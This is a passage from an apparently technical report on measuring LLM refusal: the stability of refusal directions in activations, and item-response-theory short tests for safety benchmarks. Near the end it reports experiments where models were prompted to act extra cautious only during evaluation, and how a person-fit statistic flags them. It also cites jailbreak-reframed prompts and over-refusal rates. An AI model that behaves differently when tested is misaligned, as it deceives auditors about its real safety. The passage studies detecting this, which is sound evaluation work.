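The figure for 11 prompts comes from *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a refusal score for modified versions of open-weight models. The score depends on how well a version's activations on harmful prompts align with the original model's refusal direction. Huang and colleagues built this direction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from five different prompt sets, each with 11 harmful and 11 benign prompts. The cosine similarity between directions averaged 0.939 across the ten pairs and ranged from 0.888 to 0.974. The extrapolation to 44 prompts is only a rough guide, because they constructed the sets rather than drawing them at random from a larger population.

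Their separate, narrower convergence test kept the direction fixed and varied only the number of prompts used to measure the model's alignment with it. They drew random subsets of 1 to 100 prompts from pools of 200 prompts of each type, 1,000 times at each size, and recorded the average alignment.

| Prompt type | Average over all 200 | Standard deviation with 1 prompt | With 11 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
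| Benign | −0.383 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| Harmful | 0.370 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Harmful, reframed as a jailbreak | 0.229 | 0.147 | 0.042 |

The standard deviations fall roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as expected for any average of randomly drawn prompts. With 11 prompts, the 95% margin for jailbreaks is about 0.08 around an average of 0.23, so halving that margin would take 44 prompts. The results don't measure error in the direction, because the direction never changed.

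Drawing from a finite pool also makes large subsets look too precise. Subsets of 100 prompts use half the pool, which reduces their spread by about 30% compared with independent draws from a wider population. Subsets of 200 would use the whole pool and so show no spread, but the pool's average for jailbreaks would still have a standard error of about 0.01 as an estimate of the population average.

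Using the same prompts to build the direction and to measure alignment also tends to raise the score. Huang and colleagues checked this by scoring each of the five directions on each of the five prompt sets. The average score, which combines direct harmful prompts and jailbreaks, was 0.298 when a direction was scored on its own set and 0.287 on the others. The difference was larger for the direct harmful prompts, which helped define the direction, than for the jailbreaks (0.016 against 0.006). The bias is small here, but they tested only one model and did not check whether other prompts would change the ranking of modified versions.

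### How refusal directions vary between kinds of prompt

Sampling error within one kind of prompt can be much smaller than the difference between kinds of prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or not answer directly. The sets covered crime, hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Each direction was estimated from 32 such prompts and 32 benign ones.

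For Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between directions from different sets were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions from repeated draws of 32 and 32 within a single category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling error explains very little of the difference between sets. A standard correction divides the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two within-set cosines. If both within-set cosines are 0.98, this raises an observed cosine of 0.50 only to 0.51.

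The hate speech category had at most 50 prompts, so any two of the repeated draws of 32 shared at least 14 prompts. Even if this overlap made the error look half as large as it was, the cosine for this category would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98.

The lowest within-source cosine, 0.956, came from drawing prompts across all five categories of the CoCoNot benchmark. Each draw would have contained a slightly different mix of categories, which probably added to the variation. An analyst could avoid this by drawing a fixed number of prompts from each category.

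A cosine around 0.5 is hard to interpret because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the average activations for crime requests, incomplete questions and benign prompts are equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign corner to the other two then have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even though crime requests are no closer to incomplete questions than to benign prompts. So the observed cosines alone don't show that the different kinds of refusal share a common component. Using a separate benign pool for each direction wouldn't solve this if the pools came from the same population. The analyst would need benign prompts matched to each category's topic and style.

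Joad and colleagues also compared directions computed from small samples with one computed from a pool of 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered benign ones. They give the average cosine for samples of 32 prompts of each kind as 0.96 in one place and 0.92 in another. Both figures could be correct if they describe different comparisons. If the small-sample directions have a cosine of 0.96 with the large-pool direction, they should have a cosine of about 0.96², or 0.92, with each other. When the reference direction came from XSTest, a different benchmark, the average cosine was 0.70. Changing the source of prompts changed the direction far more than drawing another small sample from the same source.

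The over-refusal direction, which points from benign prompts the model answered to benign prompts it refused, was less stable than the harmful direction. Two estimates of it had an average cosine of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the harmful direction. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.10, or 0.12 after correcting for noise. So in this model, a direction estimated from harmful prompts is a poor substitute for one estimated from over-refusals.

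### Small samples and the number of dimensions

A small sample can also give the wrong number of dimensions. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B represents a task it infers from examples in the prompt, such as matching countries with capitals. They counted the directions needed to capture 98% of the squared covariation between the model's activations and the correct answers. As the estimation set grew, the count fell from 69 to 61, then stayed at 61 or 62 for set sizes from 150 to 210.

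Tang and colleagues regard this as consistent with overestimation in small samples. Noise adds a little variation in many directions, and a rule that counts directions until they account for 98% of the total variation has to include some of them. Suppose ten real directions account for 90% of the variation in a small sample, and noise spreads the other 10% evenly over 200 directions. Reaching 98% then takes 170 directions. With four times as much data, noise accounts for only 2.7% of the variation, and 62 directions are enough. With 16 times the original data, the ten real directions are enough.

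Their data concern factual relations, not refusals, and the drop was modest. The same problem could affect any analysis of refusal data that keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Other rules can err in the opposite direction. Parallel analysis, for example, may miss a weak dimension in a small sample because the dimension's eigenvalue doesn't stand out from the noise. The analyst should therefore apply the chosen rule to every subset and plot the number of dimensions against subset size.

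### What to report

The report should include the numbers of models, developers, prompts and templates. The analyst should state which of these they resampled, how large the subsets were and whether they overlapped. The analyst should also describe how they matched components and give the agreement before and after any rotation.

Each component needs its own result, because an average can hide one stable component and one that is mostly noise. The median and the lowest 5% of results show more than the mean alone, and the shuffled table gives the baseline for comparison. An invented example for 52 models from ten developers could read:

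| Component | Median congruence, splits by developer | Lowest 5% | Median in shuffled tables | Median correlation of loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The first component would be good enough to compare the models' general tendency to refuse, but its loadings would be too uncertain to rank individual prompts. The second component agrees better than chance in most splits, but not reliably enough to name.

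For a direction inside a model, the equivalent figures are the cosine between directions estimated from separate sets of prompts from the same source, and the cosine between directions estimated from different sources. Readers also need to know the model, the layer and the benign prompts used. Publishing the model-by-prompt table with developer and template labels, or the activations for each prompt, would let readers test splits that the analyst didn't try.

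## Using the common dimensions to shorten an audit

With an item response model, an auditor can use a new model's replies to a few well-chosen prompts to predict its replies to the rest. The auditor first has to estimate the prompts' parameters from the replies of earlier models that answered all the prompts, a step called calibration.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to language models' benchmark scores. It used 100 selected questions from MMLU's roughly 14,000 to estimate recent models' full scores, with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. For a model that scores near 60%, the average over 100 random questions would typically be off by about 4 points.

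### How much one prompt reveals

In the two-parameter model, a prompt's information about a model at level θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the probability that the model refuses it. Information is highest when P is one half, because the auditor can then least predict the reply. It also grows with the square of the discrimination, so a prompt with a = 2 gives up to 1.00 and a prompt with a = 0.5 at most 0.06.

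If the auditor starts from a normal prior for θ with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error after several prompts is approximately

1/√(1 + sum of the prompts' information)

Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 10 well-matched prompts with a = 2, or about 162 with a = 0.5.

This sum overstates the information when prompts resemble each other. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that information adds up this way only if replies to different prompts are related solely through the model's level, a condition that real benchmark data violate.

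### Three steps of an adaptive test

An adaptive test sends the prompt that is most informative at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate and repeats. In this invented example, the auditor has five calibrated prompts, and each prompt's b is the value of θ at which a model refuses it half the time.

| Prompt | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.52 | At θ = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
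| A | 2 | 0 | **1.00** | sent | sent |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | **0.80** | sent |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | **0.55** |
| D | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

After each reply, the new estimate is the most probable θ given the prior and the replies so far. It solves

θ = Σ a_j(x_j − P_j)

where x_j is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and P_j is the probability of refusal at the new θ.

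1. The estimate starts at 0, so the auditor sends A. The model refuses. The solution is θ = 0.52, where P is 0.74 and 2 × (1 − 0.74) is 0.52. The standard error falls from 1 to 0.75.
2. At 0.52, B is the most informative prompt left. The model answers it, which lowers the estimate to 0.31 and the standard error to 0.63.
3. At 0.31, the auditor sends C. The model refuses, and the estimate rises to 0.58 with a standard error of 0.57.

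D would have been a poor choice at the third step because a model at 0.31 refuses it 93% of the time. Models at very different levels refuse E about equally often, so it is a poor choice at every step.

### Fixed short tests

A fixed short test sends the same selected prompts to every model. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to build one. The first repeatedly adds the prompt that most reduces the sum of the standard errors across the calibration models. The second ranks prompts by their total information over all models. With 51 prompts from the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.87 for the first method and 0.68 for the second. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The second method probably did worse because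 it picked too many prompts that separate the same models.

Adaptive tests are usually more precise than fixed tests of the same length, but they give different models different prompts. Comparisons between models then depend on the calibration being right, and the auditor can't compare two models prompt by prompt with a paired test, as they could with a fixed test.

### Savings on eight safety benchmarks

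Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested both kinds of short test on the eight benchmarks behind their three factors. In each of 20 random splits of the models, they used 75% to calibrate the prompts and choose the test, then predicted the full scores of the other 25%. They compared each test with 100 random sets that had as many prompts from each benchmark as the test did, and they used the same statistical conversion from short score to full score for both.

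The results for fixed tests of 25 prompts are below. Errors are root mean squared errors, so 0.047 means 4.7 percentage points.

| Dimension | Error, selected prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

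Selecting the prompts cut the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness and hardly at all for contextual harm.

Adaptive tests helped most when they were very short. With ten prompts, their error was 18% to 34% lower than that of ten random prompts on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 prompts, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A benchmark has a limited number of highly informative prompts, and a larger random sample will include some of them anyway. The split-half tests also showed that some prompts appeared to be among the best because of estimation error.

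### Savings on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well a short test ranks models, using the adaptive method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models and calibrated on the rest. The table shows how many prompts the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and both methods' correlations at that length.

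| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Length of adaptive test | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

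The paper's headline saving of 99.9% comes from AIR-Bench, where the six prompts are 0.1% of the benchmark. But a rank correlation of 0.90 is a modest standard. If a short test ranked ten models and swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. An auditor also can't learn from a ranking how often any of the models fails.

On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with 3,000. The small number of models is a likely reason. With ten held out, only 19 models remained to calibrate 11,435 prompts, so many of the discrimination estimates that guided the selection must have been badly wrong.

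The HarmBench result seems to conflict with the gain that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found there. The two studies used different models and prompts, and one measured the error in the score while the other measured the ranking. An auditor can't assume that adaptive selection will help on a given benchmark, even one that another group has tested. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between prompts, since selection should help more when a few prompts discriminate much better than the rest. This rule only partly fits their own results, because discrimination varied least on SimpleSafety, where selection clearly helped, and more on HarmBench, where it didn't.

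### Where the missing precision comes from

With 25 independent prompts, the binomial standard error is 0.10 for a model that refuses half of them and 0.06 for one that refuses 90%. The fixed test for refusal strictness had an error of 0.047. A plain average would need about 113 prompts to match that at a 50% refusal rate and about 41 at 90%. Even the random sets of 25 had an error of 0.062, which is below the binomial standard error for most refusal rates.

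The missing precision comes from the earlier models. Their scores show which results are plausible, and their replies show which prompts go together.

Suppose 100 harmful prompts can be ranked so that every earlier model refused all the prompts up to some point and answered the rest. One model refused the first 60, for example, and another refused the first 85. To find where a new model stops refusing, the auditor could send prompt 50, then 75 if the model refuses or 25 if it answers, and keep halving the range. If the new model follows the same ranking, seven replies would be enough to find its exact refusal rate on the 100 prompts, whereas an estimate from seven random prompts would have a binomial standard error of up to 19 percentage points.

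Now suppose the new model refuses the first 80 prompts except for ten fraud requests, all among the first 40. The search sends prompts 50 and 75 and gets two refusals, so it never sends a prompt below 50. It reports a refusal rate of 80%, although the true rate is 70%. An auditor could not detect the error from the seven replies. A random sample would be less precise, but it would give the right rate on average.

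Real short tests depend on earlier models in the same way. The basic estimator in tinyBenchmarks adds the results on the tested questions to the predicted probabilities for all the others, then divides by the total number of questions. With 100 of 14,000 questions tested, predictions make up more than 99% of the score. Maia Polo and colleagues note that this estimate varies little but can be biased, and that the bias may not disappear as the test gets longer. Their final method therefore combines it with a weighted average of the observed results, and gives that average more weight in longer tests. They expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions and pass hard ones.

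### Models unlike the earlier ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured this loss on 19 ability benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. They ran one test with the earlier and new models drawn at random from the same group, and another with the weakest half as the earlier models and the strongest 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average errors with 50 prompts, in percentage points.

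| Method | Similar new models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response model mixed with observed results | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Predictions corrected with a random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for similar models but among the worst for stronger ones. The item response methods also lost their advantage on stronger models, but did only slightly worse than the plain average.

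The last method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only one that still beat the plain average. It works like prediction-powered inference, except that it uses predictions from the earlier models' results instead of the automatic grader's labels. If the predictions are poor, the estimate loses precision but stays close to unbiased. For stronger models, the method improved on the plain average by 13% with 50 prompts but only 2% with 200.

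Zhang and colleagues conclude that a plain random sample twice as large beats every method, even for similar models. In their own averages, however, regression on 50 prompts had a slightly lower error (2.9 points) than a plain average of 100 prompts (3.3 points). The difference is small, so doubling a random sample is often the simpler choice.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that their regression method overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest. They advise against using it for models well outside the range of the earlier ones. In an audit, the same bias towards the middle would make an unusually unsafe model look safer than it is.

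An auditor can partly check whether a new model fits the pattern. At θ = 0, a model has a 78% chance of refusing prompt D and answering prompt B from the example above, but only a 1.4% chance of doing the reverse. A person-fit statistic combines such probabilities over all the replies and flags unlikely patterns. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models instructed by a system prompt to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest harm category. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the caution applied to every prompt, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model at a higher level. These tests used 196 HarmBench prompts, many more than a short test contains.

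### What a short test leaves out

A short test estimates the score on the full benchmark, which is a fixed-set rate rather than a population or deployment rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not claim that their short tests predict safety in deployment or that the same prompts will remain informative for future models.

Calibration also removes the prompts on which all the earlier models gave the same result, because these can't help rank models. In the study of eight benchmarks, removing them and the unanswered prompts reduced the total from 5,255 to 5,067. If every earlier model refused 40 requests about nerve agents, the short test would omit those requests, so a new model that complied with all 40 would get the same result as one that refused them.

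Prompts that nearly every model refuses may survive calibration, but the test will not often select them. With a = 1, a prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time has an information value of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one it refuses half the time. The test therefore tends to skip the prompts where a safe model's rare failures would appear. An error of 4.7 points is also larger than the 3.0% failure rate in the invented audit.

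### Averages of scores that point in opposite directions

Short tests also work poorly when the target is an average of conflicting scores. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a cautious model might score 95% and a permissive one 60%. On benign requests, where answering earns the point, the cautious model might score 40% and the permissive one 75%. Both models average 67.5%, so a short test can't rank them by this average because the differences between their scores cancel out but the sampling error remains.

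If the auditor reverses the benign score so that it counts refusals, the averages become 77.5% and 42.5%, and even a short test can separate the two models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same effect when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score in the average of all eight benchmarks. With 25 random prompts, the rank correlation with the full average rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Choosing the 25 prompts adaptively while keeping the original average raised the correlation only to 0.79.

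The reversed average is easier to estimate because it measures a general tendency to refuse. It can locate a model on that dimension, but it can't replace separate failure and over-refusal rates, each of which may need its own short test. Pooling unrelated dimensions into one test can also make its rankings less accurate. The rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60 when the same number of prompts had to cover all eight benchmarks.

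### When a short test is enough

Calibration can take more replies than it saves. Collecting replies to 400 prompts from 80 models takes 32,000 replies, and a 25-prompt test then saves 375 replies per model. Unless the calibration results are already public, an auditor must use the short test on 86 models before it saves more replies than calibration took. Spagliardi and colleagues took four of their six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Running 29 models on the other two cost them about $100, or roughly $3.40 per model, so a shorter test would have saved little money. They recommend running the full benchmark for one-off evaluations and for benchmarks with few prompts.

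A short test suits a developer who repeatedly compares similar models, such as successive checkpoints of one training run, and only needs to notice large changes. It also suits benchmarks where each reply is expensive to produce or grade. In both cases, the calibration should include many models from several developers and be repeated as models change.

An auditor needs a full random sample to report a failure rate with a confidence interval, to bound rare failures, or to compare harm categories. The auditor also needs one when a model comes from a new developer or was trained in a new way, because nobody yet knows whether it follows the earlier pattern. For release decisions, running a few hundred extra prompts is usually a small burden compared with the consequences of a wrong answer.

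An auditor can also combine a short test with a random sample. Suppose the short test predicts a 90% refusal rate on the full list, and the auditor then sends the model 100 random prompts from that list, which still includes the prompts removed during calibration. If the model refuses only 75 of them, the gap is 15 points, more than twice the combined standard error of about 6 points. The auditor should then discard the prediction and extend the random sample.
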